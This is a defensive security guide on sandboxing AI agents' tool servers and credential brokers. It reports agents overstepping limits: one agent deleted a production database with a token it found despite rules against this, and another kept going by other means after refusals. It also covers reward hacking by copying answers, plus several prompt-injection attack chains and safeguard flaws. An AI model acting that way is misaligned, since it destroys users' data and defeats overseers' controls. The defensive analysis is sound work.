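In Docker Sandboxes, a kit is a package that sets up an agent. It specifies which credentials the agent needs, which hosts should receive them and which header they go in. When a user first runs a third-party kit, Docker prompts them to approve the credentials and destinations, then records the answer.

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, found that Docker didn't fully check that record on later runs. The flaw is CVE-2026-136998. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, which relays a report by BleepingComputer, Docker checked whether the user had approved the AI service but not whether they had approved the host:

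1. A user approves a kit that sends an Anthropic key to `api.anthropic.com`.
2. The kit's publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, releases an update that names a different host.
3. The user runs the updated kit. Docker finds an approval for the Anthropic service and doesn't ask again.
4. The proxy adds the real key to a request and sends it to the new host.

Docker's broker delivered the key, so the attacker didn't have to escape from the microVM, and the key never entered it. Claude Code had a similar weakness when it stored only the name of an approved tool server.

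The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0 and 13 built-in integrations that shared the faulty code, including those for Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential. PCQuest says the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. The findings also can't rule it out, because Docker's policy log recorded that a connection was allowed, but not that the proxy had added a key.

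Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The proxy now sends a credential only to hosts the user approved for it, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth logins. Docker treats an approval that names no hosts as missing. Anyone who ran a third-party kit on an affected version should update, look for unfamiliar hosts in the old logs, and replace the keys if they find any or can't account for every update to the kit.

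The stricter check can leave an unattended worker without a credential. If nobody is present to approve a kit's request, Docker prints a warning and starts the sandbox without the credential, even if the kit marks it as required. The operator can write the approvals file in advance, and the worker should confirm that the login works before it begins a task.

### Other checks a broker needs

A broker should remove any other credentials from the requests it changes. Docker's proxy once removed only those whose values it recognised as its own placeholders. Code in the sandbox could therefore add a second login header containing an attacker's credential. Some services would accept that credential, and any data in the request would go to the attacker's account. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists this flaw as CVE-2026-105452, dated 8 October 2026, with a severity of 5.9 out of 10. NVIDIA's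 rule of removing every credential the agent supplies avoids the problem.

Credentials can also enter a sandbox with incoming requests. Daytona runs sandboxes that customers control over the internet, and its proxy used to pass each caller's login header to the sandbox. Daytona (2026) says code running there could read the credential from memory and use it with the caller's full permissions, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. The company fixed this within five hours of the report by removing the header at the proxy. An attacker's requests would have looked like ordinary activity in Daytona's logs.

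Some services, such as private container registries, may direct the client to a separate address to exchange its password for a token. A hostile registry could direct the client to an address controlled by an attacker, so Docker sends the password to a separate host only if the operator has approved the exact address. Approving `https://gitlab.example.com/jwt/auth` doesn't cover the same address with a trailing slash, because looser matching could send the password to a different program on the same host.

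### Tokens that work at only one server

An agent using a remote tool server still needs to log in, but it doesn't need the tracker's own token. Many remote servers use OAuth, in which an authorization server issues tokens to clients. An OAuth token can specify its audience, the service that should accept it.

Suppose a company runs the issue tracker's tool server at `tools.example.com`. The client requests a token for that address and attaches it to each call. The tool server checks the token's issuer, expiry time and audience, then contacts the tracker with a different credential that the client never receives. If an attacker steals the client's token and sends it directly to the tracker, the tracker should reject it because the token's audience is the tool server.

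Some developers skip the second credential, so their server accepts whatever token the client sends and forwards it unchanged to the service behind it. The Model Context Protocol project calls this token passthrough and forbids it in its authorization specification. Such a server also breaks the rule that it must reject tokens meant for other services.

The ban on passthrough is sensible. With passthrough, the tracker can't distinguish the user's requests from the tool server's, which makes an incident harder to investigate. A client that holds a valid tracker token can also skip the tool server and any limits it applies. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can log in to the rest. The ban does give the tool server's operator a second credential to protect, whereas passthrough lets the server store no secret of its own and has the tracker apply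 each user's own permissions.

A remote server that logs in to another service for many clients can also give the wrong client access. The Model Context Protocol project describes a case in which the server uses one fixed identity with the service's login page and lets new clients register themselves. A user who has logged in before may have a browser cookie recording their consent for that identity. If an attacker registers a client and the user clicks the attacker's link, the login page finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, giving the attacker's client access. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority for someone else a confused deputy. To prevent this, the server must ask the user to approve each client, and show where the login code will go, before it opens the service's login page.

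The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls returns a handle, such as a shopping cart ID. The client sends the handle back as an ordinary tool argument, which means it passes through the model and can end up in a transcript. Servers therefore must not accept a handle as proof of who is calling, and should check that it belongs to the user named in the token.

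A stolen token is less useful to a thief if it expires soon. FastMCP, a framework for building tool servers, recommends that you "Give the sandbox capabilities, not credentials". Each sandbox gets its own short-lived token that works only for that run, while the remote server keeps the long-lived secrets. FastMCP also warns against sharing one token among all sandboxes. The advice comes from a project that promotes its own software, but the design works with any remote server that checks its tokens.

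In the decoy-key experiment, a token that expired after an hour would have been useless to whoever emptied the OpenAI account a month later. But it wouldn't have stopped the bots that used AWS keys within a minute.

### Misuse through allowed requests

A broker prevents a server from copying the secret, but the server can still use it. Suppose hidden instructions in an issue lead the agent to copy private issues into a public one. The agent calls the tracker server, which sends its usual requests, and the broker adds the real token to each one because they all go to an approved host.

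SSH keys in Docker Sandboxes have the same limit. The private key stays on the host, where a helper signs login requests for programs in the sandbox. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, which summarises a Docker article, explains that malicious code can't copy the key but can use it while running. The code could push changes to any repository that accepts the key, if the network rules allow the connection.

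Stopping theft is still worthwhile. A thief with a copy of the credential can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it, while a malicious server behind a broker loses access when the sandbox stops. The server's requests also pass through a proxy that can log and limit them. But misuse can turn into theft if the tracker's API lets a token create further tokens, because a malicious server can request a new one and read it in the reply. Docker's reply filter looks for the secret that the proxy inserted, so it wouldn't detect a new token.

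Defenders of brokers answer that a proxy able to read requests can also check what they do. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* argues that domain rules are often too coarse and that a proxy must inspect the requests themselves. For the issue tracker, a proxy could let the server read issues and add comments in one project, but refuse all deletions and requests for new tokens. Formal sells access-control products, but its argument is consistent with the known limits of hostname filters.

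These rules work well if each action has its own method and path, such as a DELETE request to a particular issue's path. GitHub's GraphQL API receives both reads and changes at the same address, so a proxy would have to parse the request body to tell them apart. The proxy and the service must also interpret addresses in the same way. Since version 0.53.0, Docker's rules have ignored case in paths, and Docker advises operators to review any rule that relied on it.

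Scopes, limits that the service itself attaches to a token, avoid both problems. The tracker applies them however the request arrives, and they still hold if someone steals the token. In the second round of the decoy experiment, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and Help Net Security reports that nobody used those keys to run a model. The bots may have moved on to easier targets, so this doesn't show that restricted keys are useless to a determined attacker.

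Rules on method, path and scope still leave some misuse possible. For example, a server that is allowed to add comments can put private text in one. The operator has to decide beforehand which data could reach which readers, because a broker can't make that decision.

### The risk of keeping secrets in one place

A broker holds the secrets for every tool server that uses it, so one flaw in it can expose them all. If the broker decrypts traffic, it can also read everything those servers send and receive, and whoever controls its certificate authority can impersonate any website to them.

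The broker is also software with its own dependencies. Anthropic lists LiteLLM among the existing proxies that operators could use, because it can add credentials to model requests. The credential-stealing release of March 2026 was a version of LiteLLM. Operators should therefore freeze and review a broker at least as carefully as the servers behind it.

On a Mac or a Linux desktop, Docker Sandboxes keeps the broker's secrets in the system's encrypted credential store. Linux servers often have no such store, in which case Docker saves the secrets in a file that any process under the same account can read. Evaluation workers commonly run on such servers. If a worker starts a tool server under that account and outside the microVM, that tool server can read every secret in the file.

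An operator can instead have Docker fetch each secret from a password manager or cloud vault when the proxy needs it, so the file holds only a reference. This helps if someone copies the file, but less if an attacker can run programs under the same account, because the tool that fetches the secrets is already logged in.

A sandbox escape can also reach the host. In September 2026, Docker announced a critical flaw in its macOS sandboxes, CVE-2026-77179, that let code inside the microVM read and change files anywhere on the host with the user's permissions, according to The Hacker News. Such a flaw could let an attacker read or change the files that hold secrets or list where the broker may send them. Running the broker on a separate machine protects these files but adds another machine to maintain.

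Docker makes service secrets and custom secrets available to every sandbox unless the operator adds the `--sandbox` option, so a careless setup can let a tracker task use a cloud key. Using separate brokers, or at least separate secrets for each sandbox, limits how much one mistake can expose.

A broker adds code that must be trusted, which may not be justified for a single tracker token that expires in an hour and gives access only to a test project. A broker is much easier to justify for the worker's GITHUB_TOKEN, if another server needs it, because someone with a stolen copy could change real repositories long after the test has finished.

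## Limiting what one server can damage

A broker prevents the issue-tracker server from copying TRACKER_TOKEN, but the server can still make every request the token permits. The damage it can do depends on those permissions and on the files and hosts it can reach.

### What belongs in the blast radius

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone or something has to authorise more. For a tool server, an operator can write this down as four lists:

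- the files the server can read
- the files it can change
- the hosts it can contact
- the pairs of credential and permitted action, such as TRACKER_TOKEN and "delete issues in project A"

Each entry also needs to state how long the access lasts and how much work it would take to undo its worst use. Access through a copied credential can outlast the server. An edited issue may take a minute to restore, but a leak can't be undone.

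*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds a budget. Each resource has a weight between 0 and 1, and an agent can use a resource within its scope only if this holds:

```
weight of the resource ≤ agent's budget − amount already used
```

If each issue weighs 0.01 and the budget is 0.2, the agent can change at most 20 issues. An agent that passes work to a second agent can't give it a wider scope or a larger budget than its own, so the second agent's blast radius always lies within the first's. This guarantee has been proven, but it depends on software outside the agents to enforce the limits and on somebody choosing sensible weights.

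### The issue-tracker server before and after

Suppose the client starts the server without a sandbox and gives it the worker's whole environment, including four service credentials.

| Credential | Permitted actions | Pairs | Duration | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACKER_TOKEN | Read, comment on, edit and delete issues in 20 projects | 80 | 90 days | Hours, and deleted issues may be lost |
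| GITHUB_TOKEN | Read and change 10 repositories | 20 | 90 days | Hours, plus a check of everything built from them |
| AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY | Read, change and delete data in 5 storage areas | 15 | Until revoked | Days with a separate backup, impossible without one |
| MODEL_API_KEY | Run queries | 1 | Until revoked | The money is gone |

That makes 116 pairs. The AWS row holds only if the server can also find the key's identifier, which may well be in the home directory. Any other login saved there would add more pairs.

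The operator then withholds the three unneeded credentials, replaces the tracker token with one for a single project, and puts the server in a sandbox.

| Part of the set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Files readable | The whole home directory, and most of the machine | The server's program, system libraries and one working directory |
| Files writable | The whole home directory | One working directory |
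| Hosts reachable | Any | `tracker.example.com` |
| Credentials | Four | One, for one project |
| Pairs of credential and action | 116 | 3 (read, comment on and edit issues) |
| Longest duration | Until somebody revokes a key | One hour |
| Hardest change to reverse | Deleted cloud data | Edited issues |

The last row matters more than the drop from 116 pairs to 3, because the number of pairs doesn't measure how much damage each one allows. For example, a token that could only delete the production database would count as a single pair.

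The server can still damage the project's issues. If there are 400, it could rewrite them all within an hour, and restoring last night's backup would erase today's legitimate changes. It could also make small false edits that nobody notices. If outsiders can read the project, the server can publish private text there. It can also return false results to the agent.

### Leaks and deletions need different controls

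A server can leak data only if it can both read something sensitive and send it out, so blocking either one stops the leak. The issue-tracker server can still contact the tracker, but it can't post SSH keys there because the sandbox keeps it from reading them.

A prompt injection attack also requires the agent to read text that the attacker can write. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions together. A malicious server doesn't need this third condition, because its author already controls the code.

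A server can erase every file it can write to, even if it has no network access or handles only public data.

An operator can stop an agent from leaking data and still lose that data if the agent deletes it. Noma Security uses this point to criticise Meta's "Rule of Two", which allows an agent any two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it accesses sensitive data, or it changes things or communicates externally. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) describes Noma's example from July 2025, in which someone used a GitHub pull request to plant a prompt in the Amazon Q extension for VS Code. The prompt told the agent to wipe local files and delete AWS resources, but not to send any data out. Noma counts only two of the three properties here, so the rule would allow such an agent. That count is debatable, since an agent that can delete a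 company's cloud resources arguably has access to sensitive data too.

### A production database deleted without an attacker

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the deletion request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

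Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. But it was an account-level token, so it also permitted the `volumeDelete` call on any volume in the account. Nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could be used to delete the production database.

Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, but Railway disagrees. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* lists tokens for a single workspace or project, and says that a project token can be narrowed to one environment. Abdelwahab, who wrote it, concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The two accounts contradict each other on environments but partly agree on operations, because Railway's workspace and project tokens limit where a request can act but not what it can do there. A token for staging alone should have stopped this deletion,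 but it might still have let the agent delete the staging database, which a domain task doesn't need permission to do.

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the database despite written instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. Crane published the agent's "confession", which lists the rules it broke. The model wrote this explanation afterwards, so it isn't good evidence of why the agent acted, but it does confirm that the rules were in place.

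Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows Crane's message of 27 April confirming this. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the customer's own backups had only looked unavailable.

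A customer couldn't have relied on that rescue. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee answered that the same call deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through the website.

Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through its API, and Abdelwahab says the company now delays the deletion of backups too. The agent still has the same permission, but its deletions are much easier to reverse.

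### Choices that shrink the set

| Choice | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for tests and production | Removes every production entry | Everything in the test account |
| Read-only permission | Removes actions that change data | Leaks |
| One project per token | Removes the other projects | That project |
| Spending limit | Caps the bill | Work stops once something uses up the limit |
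| Expiry | Shortens the duration | Anything done before then |
| Snapshots | Lower the cost of reversal | Leaks, and changes since the last snapshot |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Puts a person in the way | Mistaken approvals |

Separate accounts limit damage the most for the least effort, because nobody has to list the dangerous actions. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, from the data-engineering newsletter alexeyondata, describes how the writer lost a course platform's whole infrastructure in February 2026 after adding a new website to the platform's existing AWS setup. Sharing the setup saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had advised keeping the two apart, but later ran a cleanup command on an old record of the infrastructure that listed the production system. The command deleted the database, which held 2.5 years of student work, and its automatic snapshots. AWS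 restored the data after 24 hours from a copy the customer couldn't see.

If a task only requires reading data, the operator should give the agent a server with a read-only token, rather than offer both read-only and write access and let the model choose. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often pick a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do.

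Permissions can also be too narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a year of deployments at one company, where tight permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information and broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. For an agent that diagnoses faults, wide read access with little or no write access is a reasonable compromise, as long as the agent has no easy way to send the data out.

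Expiry and spending limits both reduce how much a thief can spend with a stolen key. Suppose a thief with MODEL_API_KEY can run up $20 an hour in charges. If the key lasts 90 days and nobody notices, the bill reaches 90 × 24 × $20 = $43,200. If the key expires after an hour, the thief can spend $20. A $50 limit holds the loss to about $50 however long the key lasts, if the service enforces the limit promptly. The worker should have both, since a short-lived key may be impractical for a long task and a spending limit doesn't protect data.

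*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nesting these limits, with rate limits and budget caps around the sandbox and network rules. A rate limit is useful for the tracker, where no single edit does much damage. At ten edits a minute, rewriting 400 issues would take 40 minutes instead of a few seconds, which gives somebody a chance to stop it.

### Making changes reversible

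*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 207 of which describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. Harm reached outside the project in 42% of cases. While installing a tool server, one agent corrupted the client's settings file and then deleted it, losing every server's configuration and token.

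People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so these figures don't show how likely damage is in an ordinary session. They are more useful for choosing a remedy. Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion (44% versus 39%), and recovering an overwritten file requires a snapshot or an earlier version, because a grace period like Railway's only covers deletions.

Backups also have to be stored where whatever destroys the data can't destroy them too. The PocketOS backups were in the same volume as the database, and the course platform's snapshots were deleted along with its database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends placing the authority to change backup policy or remove snapshots in a separate administrative domain, which the agent can't reach even by asking for more access. The newsletter's author now keeps copies that the infrastructure tool doesn't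 manage. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and queries it, because an untested backup may not work.

For local files, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that takes snapshots as an agent works and holds its changes aside until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it. But a filesystem can't recall a request that has already left the machine, so YoloFS wouldn't have protected the PocketOS database or the text of an issue.

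### Whether approval still works

Requiring approval for irreversible actions helps only if somebody reads the request, and people often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so that figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. In a controlled test, however, a research vendor replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

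Anthropic ran the study to compare people with auto mode, its own automatic reviewer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But even if people were three times as careful with their own files, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. Pull request size didn't change, and approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period. Justified trust could explain some of the rise, but it doesn't fully explain why the reviews took longer and contained fewer comments.

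The objection is right about frequent prompts, but it is weaker against a prompt that appears once a month and concerns a production database. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Rejecting a plan may often mean only asking for changes, but the difference still suggests that people read some requests.

An approval for an irreversible action should meet three conditions:

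1. It is rare. Reversible actions go ahead without a prompt, inside the limits already described.
2. It states what the user would lose. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.
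3. The agent can't give it. Crane asks for confirmation by typing the volume's name, or by text message or email. An agent can type a name as easily as a person can, so the message is the better option, as long as the agent can't read the user's messages.

This check works best in the service that performs the action. Railway's command-line tool has a command for deleting a volume's files that won't run for an AI agent. That prevents some accidents, but the PocketOS agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, where a check in the command-line tool has no effect. A refusal also has to remove the agent's permission to perform the action by any method. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another method.

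Automatic review can help, but it doesn't stop every dangerous command. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89% of them, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. A delay before deletion works even when both the person and the automatic reviewer mistakenly approve the deletion. Among Zhong's reports where the user's awareness was known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, so a 48-hour window would often be long enough.

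### Servers that are safe alone and unsafe together

An agent usually has several tool servers and can carry text from one to another. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) gives the example of a weather server and a banking server. The weather server can't query the bank, but it can return text that leads the agent to do so and pass on the answer. Reviewing either server alone would miss the leak, because the sensitive data is on the banking server and the means of sending it out is on the weather server. The number of pairs to check grows from 10 with five servers to 45 with ten.

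Two servers can also produce an effect that neither could produce alone. In June 2025 the security firm Cyata reported flaws in the official Git tool server that Anthropic maintains, which lets an agent inspect and change code repositories. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three missing checks:

| Missing check | What it allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
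| The server didn't compare the requested path with the repository in its configuration | Access to any repository on the machine | A path check |
| The tool for creating repositories accepted any folder | Turning private folders into repositories, so that other tools could read them | Anthropic removed the tool |
| The comparison tool passed its argument to Git unchecked | Overwriting files | A check on the argument |

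An attacker could exploit all three flaws through prompt injection, for instance with a malicious README file. The Git server alone let the attacker expose and destroy files. If the agent also had Anthropic's Filesystem server, which can write files, the attacker could run code, even though neither server listed a tool for running arbitrary commands. Git can run commands named in a repository's configuration, so the attacker could write the configuration with the Filesystem server and trigger the commands with the Git server.

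Anthropic first marked the report as informative, reopened it in July after Cyata demonstrated code execution, and accepted it in September. Cyata dates the fix to 17 December 2025, but version 2025.9.25 had already removed the tool for creating repositories, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the path check came with version 2025.12.18, so users need at least that version.

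A sandbox limited to one repository would have kept the Git server out of private folders despite the flaws. It wouldn't have prevented the combined attack inside that repository, but it would have confined the attacker's code to the sandbox. This is why Techzine advises operators to evaluate an agent's permissions as a whole rather than tool by tool.

It is harder to say how common such combinations are. Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, examined hundreds of popular tool servers and skills (files of instructions that an agent loads) for eight risky capabilities. According to Security Boulevard, 60% of the servers could change data and one in four could run arbitrary code. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* adds that half of the servers able to communicate externally also took in untrusted input and could access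 sensitive data, so any one of them could leak data without a second server.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), by contrast, found that 89 of 1,360 sampled servers had a tool that could send data out, and only 2 of those also had tools for taking in outside text and reading private data. The two studies used different samples and definitions, and Noma looked at popular servers, which probably do more. Noma also has a commercial interest in a high figure. An operator can't learn much about a particular set of servers from either number, but both studies found that the danger comes from the combination of capabilities.

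Noma groups its findings into five combinations:

- untrusted input, sensitive data and a way out, which together cause leaks
- hostile instructions inside records that the agent has reason to trust
- untrusted input and the ability to run code
- broad permissions and no supervision, which allow destruction without any attacker
- access to an agent's long-term memory, which someone could use to set up small fraudulent payments

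Its remedy is to limit an agent's capabilities, autonomy and permissions, on the grounds that the three multiply. No measurement supports that claim, but the advice is practical because lowering any one of them helps when the other two have to stay high. For example, an agent with broad tools can be acceptable if a person approves its irreversible actions. It can also be acceptable to run an agent unattended if its token doesn't allow such actions.

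For the evaluation worker, the operator can compare the servers' entries to see which servers read outside text, which read private data and which can send data out. The tracker server reads outside text if outsiders can write issues, and it can send data out if outsiders can read them. If both are true, adding a file server with access to private files would give the worker all three abilities. The operator can limit the file server to the task's own folder, or run the two servers in separate sessions that don't share a transcript.

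## Running tool servers in evaluation workers

On a developer's machine, somebody starts the tool servers, answers prompts and notices when a server breaks. An evaluation worker runs unattended, usually alongside many others. Irregular, which tests unreleased models for AI companies, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

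An agent that does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000 might never do it for a single developer, but would do it about ten times in 100,000 test runs, with nobody present to refuse a request.

Test tasks also put more strain on a sandbox than ordinary work does. Testers deliberately include prompt injections or malicious code in some tasks, and in cybersecurity tests the agent's task is to break into a system. To measure what a model itself can do, testers often run it without the safeguards of the released version.

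A broken tool server is also harder to notice in an evaluation worker. A developer using the server sees the error and fixes it, but in a worker the same error can cause the model to give a wrong answer, which lowers its score.

### One run from start to finish

A program outside the sandbox, the controller, manages each run. For the issue-tracker tasks, it could follow these steps:

1. Start with an empty environment and add only the variables the run needs, such as PATH and the proxy's address.
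2. Create a temporary home directory and a working folder. Copy in the task's files, but not its answers.
3. Install the pinned tool servers while the network is open and the run has no credentials.
4. Close the network, leaving only a route to the model, if the client runs inside the sandbox, and a route to the tracker's proxy.
5. Start the tool servers inside the sandbox, with a placeholder as the value of TRACKER_TOKEN.
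6. Test the sandbox. If a test fails, mark the run invalid and go to step 10.
7. Create a token that works for one test project and expires after an hour. Give it to the credential broker, then make one harmless tool call to confirm that the login works.
8. Run the agent until it finishes or runs out of time.
9. Stop the agent and the servers, then copy out the output and logs.
10. Revoke the token, if there is one, and delete the test project.
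11. Destroy the sandbox and the temporary home.
12. Score the output on another machine or in a new sandbox.

The operator can install the servers once, save the result as an image and start every run from it. A placeholder token lets the controller test the sandbox before a real token exists. Without a broker, the controller has to create the real token before it starts the server.

Steps 10 and 11 have to happen even if the agent crashes. If the controller itself crashes, the token still expires within the hour.

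Anthropic suggests putting the working folder on an in-memory filesystem, which disappears when the container stops. If scoring depends on the agent's file changes, an overlay filesystem can store them in a separate layer, which the controller can inspect and then discard.

### What the agent must not reach

| Component | What an agent could do if it had access |
|---|---|
| Controller | Extend its own time limit or prevent the clean-up |
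| Model API key | Run queries outside the test at the owner's expense |
| Credential broker | Read the real tokens |
| Answers and scoring code | Copy an answer or change its score |
| Logs | Remove the record of what it did |
| Services that several runs share | Leave material for other runs to find |

The agent needs the model at every step, so the operator has to decide where to call the model from. The simplest arrangement is to run the agent's main loop outside the sandbox and send only tool calls into it, so that the sandbox needs no route to the model.

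For clients such as Claude Code that may have to run inside the sandbox with their tools, Anthropic describes a container with no network connection. A relay carries requests through a Unix socket to a proxy on the host, as in Claude Code's shell sandbox. Here the proxy also acts as the broker for the model API key. A microVM can do the same through a virtual socket to the host.

The proxy should accept only the kinds of model request the test needs. Some model services also offer web search or file storage. Search would let the agent read the internet despite the closed network, and storage shared by several API keys would let separate runs exchange files.

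The answers, like the keys, need to be kept where the agent can't reach them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent used a flaw in the testing interface to get the original package, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. It couldn't have done this if the original had been on a machine it couldn't contact.

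The scorer also has to treat the agent's output as untrusted. If it needs to run a program the agent wrote, it should run it in a fresh sandbox without network access, then compare the results with the expected answers outside that sandbox.

### A test system with real tool servers

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu et al., 2026) presents GrantBox, a system that follows part of this pattern. It measures how often agents misuse their access after a prompt injection. GrantBox uses ten existing MCP servers with 122 tools, which cover Alibaba's cloud, Notion, email, local files and Git, among others. Earlier benchmarks relied mostly on simplified tools written for the test.

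The agent runs outside the container that holds the tool servers. For each server, the operator supplies the address of its source code, the setup commands, the start command and the environment variables. GrantBox then works as follows:

1. A deployer downloads the server's code, installs its dependencies in the container and adjusts file paths to match.
2. A proxy converts the stdio server into one that the agent can reach over HTTP. It receives a call as a web request, writes it to the server's standard input and returns what the server writes to standard output.
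3. A manager outside the container checks that the server's process and port are active, and regularly requests its list of tools. If a check fails, the manager restarts the server or rebuilds the container.
4. A request logger records what the servers send to outside services, including login steps and parameters.
5. If a malicious request has side effects, the manager resets the container.

The conversion gives every server the same interface for health checks and logs. It also gives each server a network port, whereas a stdio server is normally reachable only by the client that started it. An operator who copies the design should let only the manager and the agent's loop connect to these ports.

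The logger runs in the same container as the servers, which is good enough for testing trusted servers. A malicious server might bypass the logger or alter its records, so a worker for untrusted servers should log at a proxy outside the container. The records can also contain credentials because they include login steps.

Resetting the container doesn't restore a deleted cloud database or recall an email. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a full test still needs real services and data behind the servers, and they plan to simulate some of the responses. Until then, each run needs its own test accounts.

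### What the agents did with their access

A language model wrote GrantBox's test requests. For an ordinary request, GrantBox picked two to five servers at random, and the model judged whether one sensible task could use them all. The model then wrote the task and listed the tools the task should need. GrantBox discarded a task if an earlier one had the same tools and purpose. Malicious requests used at most two servers, and the model added a plausible reason for each.

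This produced 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones. Of the malicious requests, 36% were attempts to steal data, 24% were attempts to disrupt infrastructure, and the rest were attempts to tamper with a workspace, destroy data or use up resources.

Each model was tested on 500 pairs of requests, one ordinary and one malicious, in each of two modes. In ReAct mode, the agent chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, while in Plan-and-Execute mode it wrote a complete plan before taking any steps. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

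| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning reduced the attack success rate for three of the four models, probably because an injected request was easier to recognise when it didn't fit the plan. DeepSeek-V3's two-point rise could easily be chance with 500 cases per mode. Most attacks succeeded even with a plan, so planning can't replace limits on what the servers can do.

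Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models tend to be easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. The evidence is weak because it comes from four models in one mode, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted manipulation best in the other mode. Newer models may also behave differently, and the study tested no defences beyond the models' own judgement.

The study doesn't report how often agents completed the ordinary requests, which would have helped to show how often the tools failed. An attack also fails if its server is down, so outages lower the measured success rate. If servers were down in 5% of cases, a true success rate of 90% would appear as 85.5%. That 4.5-point difference is about the gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 in ReAct mode. GrantBox's health checks reduce this risk, but we can't tell by how much without a failure count.

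### Where Inspect runs tool servers

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI says it built its own sandbox plugins because existing sandboxes could, for example, run Python code securely but blocked the agent's access to the internet or the filesystem. The *Model Context Protocol* guide for Inspect describes three ways to connect a tool server.

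| Function | Where the server runs | What a malicious server could reach |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp_server_stdio()` | Beside the program that runs the evaluation | Whatever that program's account can reach |
| `mcp_server_sandbox()` | Inside the test's sandbox | Whatever the sandbox allows |
| `mcp_server_sse()` | At a web address, usually on another machine | The calls it receives and its own machine |

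The first two functions have similar names but give a server very different access. The guide's opening example starts a Git server with `mcp_server_stdio()`, which places it outside the sandbox, on the machine that runs the evaluation. That machine often holds the model keys and the answers.

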